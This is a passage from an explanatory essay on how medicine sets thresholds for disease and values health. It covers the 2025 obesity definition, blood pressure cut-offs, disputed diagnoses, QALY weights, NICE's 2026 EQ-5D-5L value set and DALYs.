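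*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting examples of how sure doctors need to be before treating. They may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because untreated malaria can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic.

The formula assumes a hidden fact, such as an infection that is either there or not. Often nothing of the kind is hidden. Someone who has had a blood clot wants to know whether to keep taking an anticoagulant, and the drug is meant to prevent another clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that if the next clot counts as the disease, the formula counts it twice, once in the chance of disease and once in the benefit of treatment. They instead take the patient's condition as certain and ask how high her risk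 without treatment must be. If the drug removes a share r of that risk and itself causes harm with probability h, it is worth taking when

risk > h / r

Suppose an anticoagulant prevents a quarter of clots and causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients. If a bleed is exactly as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when a patient's risk of a clot is above 8%. For a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the threshold is 16%.

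Both formulas determine whom doctors should treat, which is a different question from who is ill. A healthy traveller may be wise to take malaria tablets, and a mild cold is a disease that isn't worth treating. An authority can draw the line for disease where treatment becomes worthwhile, but then the line will move whenever somebody invents a safer drug.

### The 2025 definition of obesity

Doctors usually diagnose obesity from the body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The threshold is 30 for most populations. BMI doesn't distinguish fat from muscle, so some athletes are above the threshold, while old people who have lost muscle can be below it despite having a lot of fat.

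In January 2025 a commission of 58 experts, organised with the journal *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*, proposed a replacement in *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (Rubino, Cummings and colleagues, 2025). It has two steps. In the first, the doctor confirms that the patient has too much fat, either by measuring it directly, for instance with a body scan, or by using three tape-measure figures: waist, waist relative to hips, and waist relative to height. One high figure is enough if BMI is also above the cutoff, and two are enough whatever the BMI. If BMI is above 40, the doctor can skip this check.

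The second step is to find out whether the fat is already doing damage. The commission lists 18 signs for adults, including breathlessness, interrupted breathing during sleep, heart failure, raised blood pressure, incontinence and severe knee pain with stiffness. Another is difficulty with basic activities such as bathing and dressing, beyond what is normal for the patient's age. A patient who has at least one of these signs because of excess fat has clinical obesity, and someone with excess fat but none of the signs has preclinical obesity. The commission regards clinical obesity as a chronic disease and preclinical obesity as a risk, not a disease.

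The commissioners initially disagreed about whether obesity is a disease. In an early survey, about a third said yes, more than half said it sometimes is, and the rest said no. After they divided obesity into two categories, at least 90% of them agreed to each definition and criterion.

The split makes good practical sense. Many insurers pay for obesity treatment only if the patient has another disease as well, so they can refuse a woman whose weight makes it hard for her to breathe if she doesn't have a disease such as diabetes. The new definition would let her qualify because of her breathing problems alone. It would also stop doctors from calling people ill when their organs work normally and may go on doing so for decades.

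Rubino and colleagues insist that whether obesity is a disease is a medical question, and that the effects of the label, however desirable, shouldn't decide it. So they set aside the hope that calling obesity a disease would reduce stigma. But they also appeal to the label's effects when they warn that if everyone over the BMI line were classed as having a disease, 30–40% of people in some countries would become eligible overnight for disability claims or expensive treatment. Elsewhere they are more candid, accepting that risk rises continuously with fat and saying they separate health from illness "for clinical and policy-related purposes".

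Their main argument, which doesn't depend on costs, is that a disease must be able to cause illness and that a mere risk factor is not a disease. They also accept that an early cancer can be a disease before it causes any signs, because it typically leads to illness. Many people with excess fat never become ill from it. So such a cancer and preclinical obesity differ partly in how likely they are to cause harm, and the commission has had to decide how likely harm must be for a condition to count as a disease.

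### How many people the new line includes

Fourman, Awwad and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort*, applied the definition to 301,026 American adults in a national research programme. By BMI alone, 42.9% had obesity, compared with 68.6% under the new definition. Only 678 people were no longer classed as having obesity, while 78,047 were newly included because at least two of their tape measurements were high. Of those with obesity under the new definition, 52.7% had clinical obesity, which was 36.1% of the whole group. Many more people therefore have obesity under the new definition, but somewhat fewer have a disease than if everyone with obesity by BMI were considered ill.

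The researchers also followed the participants' records for a median of four years. People with clinical obesity died at 2.7 times the rate of people who had neither obesity nor any of the listed signs, after adjustment for age, sex, race and smoking. Preclinical obesity brought no clear increase in deaths, which supports the commission's split. However, people with the same signs but no obesity died at 2.8 times the rate of the comparison group, so the organ problems seem to predict death about equally well with or without obesity. Preclinical obesity also carried a risk, since people who had it developed diabetes at more than three times the rate of the comparison group.

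The definition requires that the fat caused the organ trouble. Fourman and colleagues could not establish this, so they counted everyone who had both, as they expect busy doctors will. They point out that the best evidence would be improvement after obesity treatment, but the patient needs the diagnosis before she can get the treatment.

The totals also depend on the cut-offs chosen for body measurements. Al-Roub, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Body Mass Index and Anthropometric Criteria to Assess Obesity*, used a national survey of 14,414 people, weighted to represent the adult population. When they counted a waist of more than half a person's height as too large, 75.2% of American adults had obesity. Raising that one cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the figure to 58.4%, a difference of about 40 million people. For someone 170 centimetres tall, the change raises the waist cut-off from 85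 to 102 centimetres. The figure falls much more for men (from 76% to 52%) than for women (from 74% to 65%).

Al-Roub and colleagues also mention an earlier study that applied the definition using only body scans and waist circumference. It found obesity in 39% of adults, almost the same as with BMI. One published definition has given totals of 39%, 58% and 75% for the same country, depending on how researchers measured fat and where they put one cut-off. Dunkel (2025) notes in *New Obesity Definitions* that the commission had not formally fixed the cut-offs. Researchers took 0.5 from the supplement to the commission's report, while 0.6 is the British cut-off for high central fat.

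### Overdiagnosis

Rubino and colleagues reject a blanket disease label mainly because they fear overdiagnosis. An overdiagnosed patient is correctly diagnosed with a condition that would never have harmed her. The best-known example comes from South Korea, where many clinics began offering cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid. Diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, while deaths from it hardly changed. Most of the extra patients did have cancer, and many had their thyroid removed because of a tumour that would probably never have harmed them.

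Nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed, because once a patient has been treated, we can't see how she would have done without treatment. Researchers can only compare populations. Any line that includes more of the people who will come to harm also includes more of those who won't. The number of people who won't come to harm that we should accept for each person who will is again the ratio of B to H.

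The obesity commission expects its split to reduce overdiagnosis, because people with preclinical obesity will mostly need advice and monitoring. Dunkel is less confident. The commission also allows drugs and surgery for preclinical obesity when the risk is high enough, but it hasn't said how high, and patients have heard for years that obesity is a disease. She expects many patients and doctors to overestimate the danger, and some doctors to blame a patient's every complaint on weight. Her worry seems justified until somebody sets the missing cut-offs.

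The split would also change who gets treatment. Among people without diabetes, Fourman and colleagues found that 51% of those who now qualify for obesity drugs don't have clinical obesity, and that 22% of those with clinical obesity don't qualify. *Prevalence of Pre‐Clinical Obesity Among US Adults* mentions some doctors' complaint that the list of signs leaves out type 2 diabetes, although few conditions are more closely tied to body fat. The commission left it out on the grounds that it is a separate disease with further causes of its own. That may be right as classification, but it oddly means that a heavy woman with diabetes and no other health problems has "preclinical" obesity.

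### Blood pressure

Raised blood pressure was the most common sign of clinical obesity in Fourman and colleagues' data, and its own cut-off is disputed. Doctors record two figures in millimetres of mercury, the pressure when the heart beats and the pressure between beats. The risk of dying from a stroke or heart disease rises steadily from about 115/75 upwards, with no point at which the danger suddenly begins. In middle age, the risk roughly doubles with each increase of 20/10.

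For many years American guidelines defined hypertension as 140/90 or more. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the line to 130/80. Paul Muntner and colleagues estimated from national survey data that this raised the share of adults with hypertension from 32% to 46%, adding about 31 million people. But the guideline recommended drugs for only about 4 million more people, because it advised most of the newly diagnosed to change their diet and exercise first.

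The main new evidence was SPRINT, a trial in 9,361 people who already had a high risk of heart disease. Doctors aimed for an upper figure below 120 in one half and below 140 in the other. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 1.65% of the first group and 2.19% of the second per year, so treating about 185 people more strictly for a year prevented one event. The stricter group also had more fainting and more kidney injury. SPRINT is good evidence for treating high-risk patients more intensively, but weaker evidence for telling a low-risk person of 40 that she has hypertension. The American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the 2017 guideline.

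The American guideline of August 2025 keeps the threshold for hypertension at 130/80. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline keeps it at 140/90 and classes readings just below that as "elevated". A woman with a reading of 134/84 therefore has hypertension in Chicago but not in Paris. If she also has a large waist and no other problem, she may have clinical obesity in Chicago and preclinical obesity in Paris, because the commission's list includes only "raised" blood pressure, with no threshold.

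The two guidelines are closer on treatment than on names. Both recommend drugs from 130/80 for people at high risk if changing their habits isn't enough. The American one counts a 7.5% predicted risk of a heart attack, stroke or heart failure over ten years as high. The second formula shows the judgement behind that figure. If drugs prevent a quarter of such events, they lower a 7.5% risk by about 1.9 percentage points. Starting drugs at that risk makes sense only if ten years of tablets, check-ups and side effects are less bad than a 1.9% chance of such an event. Most people would probably think they are, but someone who faints on the tablets might not.

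### Disputes that better measurement would not settle

People generally agree which direction is worse for obesity and blood pressure, but disagree about where to set the threshold for illness. Other disputes are about whether a condition is unhealthy at all.

The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until December 1973, when its board voted to remove it. Opponents forced a ballot of the members, who upheld the decision the following spring by 5,854 votes to 3,810. Part of the argument was about facts. Irving Bieber, a psychoanalyst who defended the diagnosis, had studied 106 homosexual men, all in psychoanalysis, and people in analysis tend to be troubled whatever their orientation. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker had recruited 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men who were not in treatment. When she gave experts their personality test results without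 saying whose they were, the experts rated the two groups as equally well adjusted and could not tell them apart.

Hooker's results refuted the claim that homosexuality always comes with mental disturbance, but not the view that attraction to the same sex is itself the disturbance, or Boorse's view that any interference with reproduction is a disease. To answer such views, the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer proposed that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's ability to function socially. This was a decision about which harms count, and it left another value judgment to make about men whose distress came from the way others treated them. The association at first kept a diagnosis for homosexual people who were unhappy with their orientation, with no equivalent for unhappy heterosexuals. It dropped homosexuality as a named diagnosis altogether in 1987.

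No experiment could have shown whether a life without heterosexual desire lacks anything, so someone had to decide. People sometimes mock the idea of voting on a disease, and they would be right if the vote had been on what Hooker's experts could tell from the tests.

The WHO publishes the International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to record illnesses and causes of death. A draft of the eleventh edition replaced the entry "senility" with "old age". Doctors and organisations of older people objected that this would encourage ageism and give doctors an excuse to stop looking for a treatable cause. Some researchers who study ageing wanted the new entry, because official recognition might help them get money and approval for drugs that slow ageing. Both sides knew that strength, immunity and memory tend to decline with age and that the risk of death climbs steeply, but they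 disagreed about whether medicine should treat a decline that happens to everyone as a problem to solve.

The organisation changed the entry to "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity" shortly before the new edition took effect in 2022. Neither version listed old age as a disease, because the entry sits in a chapter for symptoms and findings. The new wording still matters because it describes the abilities a person has lost, and a fit woman of 90 may have lost very little. It also brings back the question of degree, since someone must decide how much decline is enough for the entry to apply.

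Grief involves both kinds of dispute. In 2022 the American Psychiatric Association added prolonged grief disorder to its manual. An adult qualifies if someone close to her died at least a year ago and she still longs for or thinks about that person nearly every day. She must also have at least three of eight further symptoms, such as numbness or a sense that life is meaningless, and suffer or function badly as a result. The International Classification of Diseases requires only six months. A widow in her eighth month of such grief may therefore have a disorder under the International Classification but not under the American manual.

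Researchers have found that many people in this state remain in it for years, that it can occur without depression, and that a therapy designed for it works. In one trial, 83% of patients who received the therapy with a placebo improved, compared with 55% of those given only the placebo. Critics can accept all of this and still deny that the widow is ill, because a treatment can work on something that isn't a disease, as contraceptive pills do on fertility. They think that intense grief can be a normal result of having loved someone, and that a diagnosis implies she is mourning wrongly. Supporters reply that without a diagnosis she may get no help, at least where insurers require one.

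Both manuals also require that the widow's grief go beyond what her culture or religion expects. This protects people whose traditions prescribe long mourning, but it makes the diagnosis explicitly depend on a value judgment, because the doctor has to know how long people in her community think she ought to grieve.

### Where programme A's patients fall

Suppose the authority now counts a skin condition as a disease only if the affected patch is larger than the patient's palm. Half of programme A's patients have smaller patches, so A now relieves 175 people of a disease instead of 350. Its cost per person counted doubles, although the cream, the itching and the relief have not changed.

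On a simple headcount A still comes first, with 175 people against B's 30 and C's one. B would help more people than A only if the line excluded more than nine-tenths of A's patients. If A were compared with a closer rival, such as a programme that treats 200 people for asthma, moving the line from the size of a thumbnail to the size of a palm would be enough to change which programme helped more people.

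The rule also counts a man whose patch is slightly larger than his palm as a full case, the same as a woman whose skin is raw from neck to ankle, but if his patch were slightly smaller than his palm, it would not count him at all. The authority could avoid this by weighting each person by how severe their condition is, but it would then need a number for every state of the skin, on a scale that also covers a year of cancer.

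## Giving numbers to states of health

Dermatologists grade rashes and oncologists grade tumours, but the two kinds of grade share no unit, so the authority cannot use either as its scale.

Health economists usually choose a scale on which 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. They call a state's position on the scale its quality weight, and they multiply each year of life by its weight to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Lalumera (2025), in *Health, Well-Being, and Quality of Life*, gives an example that comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for. With the best current treatment, a patient will live for one year at a weight of 0.4. With a new drug, she will live for a year and a quarter at 0.6. She gains

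1.25 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.35 QALYs

The drug costs £7,000 more than the current treatment, so the cost per QALY is £20,000. Of the 0.35 QALYs gained, only 0.15 come from the extra three months. The other 0.2 come from a better first year and depend entirely on the weights. The source of the weights matters a good deal, because if the weight with the new drug were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the cost per QALY would be about £31,000.

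### Five questions about today

NICE's weights start from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which European researchers developed around 1990. People rate their health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities (such as work, study or housework), pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the original version they choose one of three levels for each dimension, which allows 3⁵ = 243 states. A version with five levels came out in 2009 and allows 5⁵ = 3,125. Researchers write a state as five digits, so 11111 means no problems, and 11121 means some pain or discomfort but no other problems.

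The questionnaire is short enough to add to almost any trial, and it allows comparisons between patients who have nothing medically in common. But it captures other aspects of a condition only if they affect one of the five answers. The EQ-5D has no question about sleep, tiredness, sight or hearing. A patient with a skin condition has to report her itching as "discomfort", and if she hates how she looks, the closest answer is "anxiety or depression".

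A fit person with a silent tumour can truthfully answer "no problems" five times and score 1, and so can an infertile person who doesn't want children. Boorse would say that both have a disease. So an authority that adopted his definition and then measured health with the EQ-5D would have switched to a definition based on how people feel and what they can do. The same applies to longer questionnaires. Lalumera reports that hospital patients with fractures can score lower than patients with leukaemia on the 36-question SF-36, because leukaemia doesn't immediately stop people from climbing stairs.

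Adding dimensions would help some patients, but a sixth would raise the number of states to 15,625. Scores from the longer version also couldn't be compared with decades of older data. Whoever chooses the dimensions also has to decide which losses are losses of health. Loneliness can be worse than a sore knee, but a questionnaire that included it would be close to the WHO's definition.

### How many years would you give up?

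The five digits describe a state without saying how bad it is. To find out, interviewers most often use the time trade-off. They ask someone to imagine living in the state for ten years and then dying, and offer her a shorter life in full health instead. They vary the length of the shorter life until she can't choose between the two. If that happens at seven years, she values ten years in the state as much as seven healthy ones:

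10 × weight = 7 × 1, so the weight is 0.7

The calculation assumes that every year in the state is equally bad. That may be wrong for severe pain, which some people could tolerate for a month but not for ten years.

People consider some states worse than being dead. No length of life in full health is as bad as ten years in such a state, because even zero years would be better. For these states, interviewers now add ten years of full health before the ten bad ones and ask how many healthy years, followed by death, would be just as good as the whole twenty. Someone who answers six would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the weight is (6 − 10)/10 = −0.4. The lowest possible answer is zero years, which gives −1. People who would need more than ten healthy years to make up for the bad ones also get −1, because the interview can't record the difference.

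Interviewers in Britain's first large survey, in 1993, used another method. They asked people to choose between dying at once and living for ten years, first in the bad state and then in full health. Suppose a woman would accept one year in the bad state only if nine healthy years followed. Taken literally, her answer means that the bad year is worth −9. Such answers would have dominated the average, so the researchers rescaled them to lie between 0 and −1, and hers became −0.9. The rescaling was probably sensible, but nothing in her answer justified it. It also made relief from the very worst states look less valuable than people's answers had implied.

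Daniel Hausman raises a more basic objection, which Lalumera discusses. A person may prefer ten years in poor health to seven in good health because she wants to finish a long project. Her choice reflects her plans, and it would be odd to conclude from it that she is healthy. An economist could reply that health matters to people because of what they want to do with their lives, and that individual plans will cancel out across hundreds of interviews. But they cancel out only if they push answers equally in both directions. Wanting to finish a book and wanting to see one's children grow up are both reasons to hold on to years, and both make poor health look better than it is. People who care less about the distant future give up their last years more readily, which pushes the other way, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to be the same size.

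### From a few interviews to every state

There are too many states, 3,125 in all, to ask the public about each one. For the newest British study, reported in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and six other researchers, 2026), interviewers asked 1,200 adults about 102 states. Each person valued ten of them, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, the professional society whose journal published the study. A statistical model estimated values for the other 3,023 states. The resulting table or formula, which gives a weight for every state, is called a value set.

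The value set from the 1993 interviews is simple enough to use by hand. Everyone starts at 1. Anyone with a problem of any kind loses 0.081, and moderate pain or discomfort takes off another 0.123. A patient with moderate itching and nothing else is in state 11121, and her weight is

1 − 0.081 − 0.123 = 0.796

If the itching also causes her some problems at work, her weight falls by a further 0.036, to 0.760. If it gets so bad that she can't work or do any of her usual activities, the deduction for usual activities rises by only 0.058, from 0.036 to 0.094. But the 1993 value set also subtracts 0.269 for anyone with at least one answer at the worst level, so her weight drops to 0.433.

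Most of that drop comes from the extra 0.269, which is deducted only once, however many answers are at the worst level. If she had already been extremely depressed, losing the ability to work would have lowered her weight by only 0.058. The researchers included the extra deduction because it helped the model fit what people had said. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, found that it applies to 211 of the 243 states. They also point out a gap at the top of the scale, where the best state short of full health has a weight of 0.883. So under this value set, a drug that removes someone's last slight problem always gains at least 0.117, even if the patient had hardly noticed the problem.

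### Patients or the public?

Patients fill in the questionnaire, but Schneider (2024) notes in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* that the weights usually reflect the preferences of the general population and only occasionally those of patients. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) says that NICE requires weights from a representative sample of the public. Sweden's authority for drug subsidies instead prefers weights from people who are in the health state themselves.

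The choice matters because the two groups disagree. Lalumera reports that people with no experience of blindness or hearing loss often consider these conditions more debilitating than people who live with them do. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 similar healthy people and prompted them to record their moods over a week. The patients' moods hardly differed from those of the healthy people, who had expected dialysis to make them much less happy.

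One explanation is that outsiders misjudge what blindness is like. When they imagine being blind, they think about the first terrible weeks and the things they would no longer do, but not about learning to use a cane and a screen reader, or about the many parts of a day for which eyesight makes no difference. If this is the whole explanation, the patients are better informed, and the public is poorly placed to put a value on blindness.

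But patients' judgements also change for reasons other than better information. Some patients acquire skills or find new things to care about, and their lives really improve. Others expect less than they used to. Someone who says her health is good may also mean that it is good for a person on dialysis. Most people would want to count the real improvements, but not the lowered expectations or the change in what patients compare themselves with. The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that people in lasting deprivation learn to be content with little, and that their contentment is a poor reason to leave them deprived.

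Other evidence counts against simply trusting current patients. Richard Lucas followed people in Germany and Britain from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their satisfaction with life fell, and most of the fall lasted, so adaptation is often incomplete. Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the belly through which waste leaves the body, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. In a time trade-off, the former patients gave life with a colostomy a lower weight than the current patients did, though both groups had experienced it. The survey doesn't show why. The former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or people who still have a colostomy may have a strong motive to make their peace with it.

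Defenders of public weights also argue that the public pays for the health service and that anyone might fall ill. On this view, the weights should reflect what people want from their insurance before they know which illness they will get. This is a good argument for letting the public decide how to share out the money, but a weaker one for letting people decide how bad blindness is if they are wrong about what it is like, because people buying insurance also want accurate information about the risks.

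Neither the public's weights nor patients' weights are always better for disabled people. Suppose the public gives blindness a weight of 0.6 and blind people give it 0.9. An operation that restores someone's sight for ten years then gains 4 QALYs on the public's weight but only 1 on the patients', so blind people who report coping well would make a cure look less worth funding. But saving a blind person's life for ten years gains 9 QALYs on the patients' weight and only 6 on the public's. Many disabled people object to QALYs because saving their lives seems to count for less than saving other people's, and patients' weights would reduce that difference.

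An authority has to use the same weights for saving lives and for cures. If it used the patients' weight for saving lives and the public's weight for cures, then saving the life of a blind person who lives ten more years, and restoring her sight, would gain 9 + 4 = 13 QALYs, even though ten years in full health count as only 10. A more promising compromise is to keep asking the public, but first tell them how people with the condition live, including how much most of them adapt. Whoever writes that briefing still has to decide whether to describe a patient's lowered expectations as coping or as part of the damage.

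### Asking who is healthier

Hausman objected that preferences about a life are not judgements about health. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health each country's population loses to each disease, avoids this objection by using questions about health itself. It counts disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost. On its scale of weights, 0 is full health and 1 is as bad as being dead, the reverse of quality weights.

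For the 2010 edition, researchers surveyed about 30,000 people, some in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States and the rest through a website. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people and said which was healthier. The more the respondents agreed, the further apart the researchers placed the two states of health. From many such pairs, they worked out the relative positions of 220 states. These positions don't show how any state compares with death, so the researchers also asked some of the web respondents to compare a programme that prevents 1,000 deaths with one that prevents a larger number of people from getting a lifelong illness.

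One advantage of the method is that people who have never been to school can say which of two people is healthier, while the time trade-off is hard even for graduates. The results were also similar from place to place. The correlation between each survey's answers and the pooled results was 0.9 or more, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. However, the pooled results include each survey's own answers, which raises these correlations.

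Some of the weights were very different from earlier ones. Blindness had a weight of about 0.6 in the editions before 2010, when panels of health professionals had supplied many of the weights, and about 0.2 afterwards. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from about 0.03 in the 2010 edition to about 0.2 in the next one, three years later. Deaf people's lives had not become several times worse in that time, but the researchers had rewritten the description that respondents read to mention difficulty in communicating and the distress it can cause.

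Erik Nord, a Norwegian health economist, objected that the question is unclear. A blind woman who runs marathons is in one sense perfectly healthy, and respondents who thought of health in that sense would have given blindness a low weight without thinking it a small misfortune. Other respondents may have thought about pain, the risk of dying, or how much the person could do. The study adds up all their answers as if they were about the same thing.

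The 2010 edition rated cannabis dependence as more limiting than severe intellectual disability, a result many people found hard to accept. Lalumera cites it as an example of how prejudice can distort weights. Respondents who compared a cannabis user with someone born with an intellectual disability may have been influenced by the user's habits or by disapproval of his character, both of which lowered health ratings in the vignette experiments. This explanation is a guess, but it illustrates the risk of using the ordinary word "healthier" in a survey, when the people who wrote the question and the people who answer it may mean different things by it.

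A time trade-off is a fairly clear task, but people's answers may not be judgements about health. The Global Burden of Disease question is certainly about health, but respondents answer it using whatever sense of "health" they have in mind.

### NICE changes its value set

Until 2026 NICE relied on the value set from 1993. By then many trials were using the five-level questionnaire, so analysts had to convert its answers before applying the old weights. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) had presented a five-level value set for England, but NICE turned it down after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling. NICE asked for a new study with stricter checks, and Rowen and colleagues carried out the interviews for it in 2023.

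NICE gave several reasons for adopting the new value set. The British population and its attitudes have changed since the early 1990s, and so have the methods for interviewing people and modelling their answers. The five-level questionnaire also picks up smaller differences between patients. Mumford, Candlish and colleagues give a further argument in *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, an abstract for a conference in November 2026. They looked at every way a patient can get worse by one level on one dimension. The score went up in 11.4% of these cases with a conversion of the kind NICE had been using, and in none of them with the new value set.

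In the new weights, anxiety or depression and usual activities matter relatively more than before, and mobility and self-care relatively less, according to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation. Pain or discomfort still matters most. The change to the spacing of the scale had the largest consequences. The value of the worst state rose only slightly, from −0.594 to −0.567, but Biz and colleagues report that the average across all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. When they converted the weights used in real appraisals, nearly all of them rose, and the lowest rose most.

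A new value set can change a drug's measured benefit even when the drug works exactly as before. Suppose, for simplicity, that a bad state has a weight of 0.5 on the old value set and 0.6 on the new one, while a mild state has 0.8 on both. A drug that keeps someone alive for a year in the bad state now gains 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5, while a drug that moves someone from the bad state to the mild one for a year gains 0.2 instead of 0.3.

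Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 decisions that NICE published between 2016 and 2024, changing only the weights in the economic models. The table gives the medians as NICE reports them.

| Type of drug | Decisions | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other drugs that extend life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other drugs that don't extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

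The last column follows from the one before it. If a drug costs as much as before but gains only 63% of the QALYs, each QALY costs 1/0.63, or about 1.59, times as much. All 17 cancer drugs became better value. All 11 drugs in the bottom row, which treat conditions including migraine, ulcerative colitis, hair loss, eczema and psoriasis, became worse value. The decisions in the middle row split seven to four.

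NICE warns that the 58.8% figure is uncertain, because 11 decisions can't represent every treatment that improves quality of life. Biz and colleagues agree that their sample may not be typical of NICE's work, but are confident about the general pattern because it follows from how the two value sets space out the health states. Their confidence in the direction of the effect seems justified, but its size will vary a lot with the drug and the symptom it relieves.

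It is less clear that the new value set shows a change in what British people care about. NICE's question-and-answer page, *The EQ-5D-5L*, says that people are now less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, but that the result also reflects the new questionnaire and methods. The 2017 value set that NICE rejected suggests how large such effects can be. It came from interviews in England about ten years before the new ones, and its worst state had a weight of −0.285, compared with −0.567 in the new set. Only 5.1% of its states were worse than dead, compared with over a third in the 1993 set. The English public is unlikely to have changed its views that much and then changed them back.

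The most interesting criticism is about the time trade-off question, which asks people to think about their own lives. OHE points out that when researchers ask instead how the health service should treat patients near the end of life, many people would rather improve those patients' quality of life than extend their lives. The new value set tends to favour extending life. Both findings can be true, since a person can want to prolong her own life and still think that public money would do more good elsewhere. But NICE uses the weights to decide how to spend public money, so it isn't obvious that answers about one's own life are the right ones to use.

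The drug industry's objections were more practical. Lamb (2026), writing for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns that patients could lose access to some medicines or get them only with restrictions. The association recalculated 71 appraisals and found effects that also varied by type of disease. It represents the companies that sell these medicines, so it has an interest in the answer, but NICE's own assessment also names groups who may lose out, including people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis.

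NICE doesn't expect much harm to access. Most of the drugs in the bottom row had gained very few QALYs, so even a small price cut can lower their cost per QALY considerably. To return to the old cost per QALY, the drug's extra cost has to fall by the same 37% as the QALYs. A small discount may be enough when the rival treatment is nearly as expensive, but a large one may be needed when the alternative is a cheap cream. Whether NICE is right therefore depends partly on what discounts companies will accept. NICE also promised to brief its committees about the groups at risk and to remind them that they can accept other questionnaires when the EQ-5D is unsuitable for a condition.

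Lamb reports that NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026. Under the plan NICE put out for consultation in April, the new weights apply only to evaluations that start after it updates its manuals, and it won't reopen old decisions just because the weights have changed. For some years, then, NICE may reach different verdicts on two drugs for the same disease partly because of when it began evaluating each one.

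### The programmes in QALYs

The authority can now measure its three programmes on one scale. Suppose that a typical patient in programme A has moderate itching and no other problem. Her weight on the 1993 value set is 0.796, so clearing her skin gains about 0.2. If 0.2 is the average gain, a year of relief for all 350 patients comes to 350 × 0.2 = 70 QALYs. A cancer patient in programme B who has moderate pain and no other problem is in the same state, 11121, so her weight is also about 0.8. Two extra years for 30 such patients come to 30 × 2 × 0.8 = 48 QALYs. The newborn in programme C lives 80 years in full health, which comes to 80 QALYs. C therefore ranks first, A second and B third.

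If we apply the median changes from NICE's decisions, purely as an illustration, A loses 37.0% and falls to 44 QALYs, while B gains 13.7% and rises to 55, overtaking A. The change to B is probably too generous, because it is equivalent to raising the cancer patients' weight from 0.8 to 0.91, and the new value set raises high weights less than low ones. But if A loses 37%, B overtakes it even without a gain, since B's original 48 QALYs are more than 44. C stays at 80 on either value set because a year in full health always has a weight of 1. That total also assumes that the child's eightieth year counts as much as her first.

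## Counting years, deaths and people

Most of programme C's benefit lies decades ahead, so counting later years for less shrinks its measured benefit the most. The researchers who designed the DALY, the Global Burden of Disease study's unit of lost health, had to decide whether to do this. They also had to decide how long a person ought to live, and whether a year at 25 matters more than a year at 5.

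### How long people ought to live

Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, give the DALY as a sum:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with an illness × its weight)

Unlike quality weights, these weights are higher for worse health. Suppose a woman lives for ten years with a disease whose weight is 0.3 and then dies of it, when she could have expected to live 35 more years. She loses 10 × 0.3 + 35 = 38 DALYs. In the study's yearly totals, someone who has been deaf since childhood adds one weighted year to each year's total, while a child who dies adds all her lost years to the total for the year of her death.

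Analysts can calculate QALYs from the years people live, but to count the years lost to death for DALYs, they must decide how long people should have lived. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, treats this as one of four social choices behind the DALY. The first Global Burden of Disease study used an ideal lifespan of 82.5 years for women and 80 for men, according to *The Burden of Tick-Borne Encephalitis in Disability-Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Slovenia*. Since the 2010 edition, researchers have used the longest remaining life expectancy recorded in any country for each age, with no difference between the sexes, so a newborn's death now counts as about 86 lost years.

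Researchers have a moral reason to use one ideal life expectancy for every country. If they measured each country against its own, a baby's death would count for less where people die young, and a poor country's health problems would look smaller because it is poor. But a programme that saves a baby adds only the years she goes on to live, so analysts who evaluate programmes often use local life expectancy. A girl's death may therefore count as 86 DALYs in the burden study, while preventing it with a vaccine counts as only 60.

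The example also assumes that the newborn in programme C lives 80 years in full health, which hardly anyone does. Turner and colleagues cite an English study that put life expectancy at birth at 79.67 years for men and 83.33 for women. Weighting each year by people's average health at that age reduced the figures to 68.21 and 68.24, almost eliminating women's advantage. With an average English baby, programme C would therefore gain about 68 QALYs, slightly fewer than programme A's 70.

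### A year now or a year later

Discounting counts a year of health for less the further in the future it lies. At a rate of 3% a year, a healthy year ten years from now counts for about a quarter less than one today. In the continuous version, a moment t years from now has a weight of e^(−rt), where r is the rate and e is about 2.718. Adding up these weights over L years in full health gives

(1 − e^(−rL))/r

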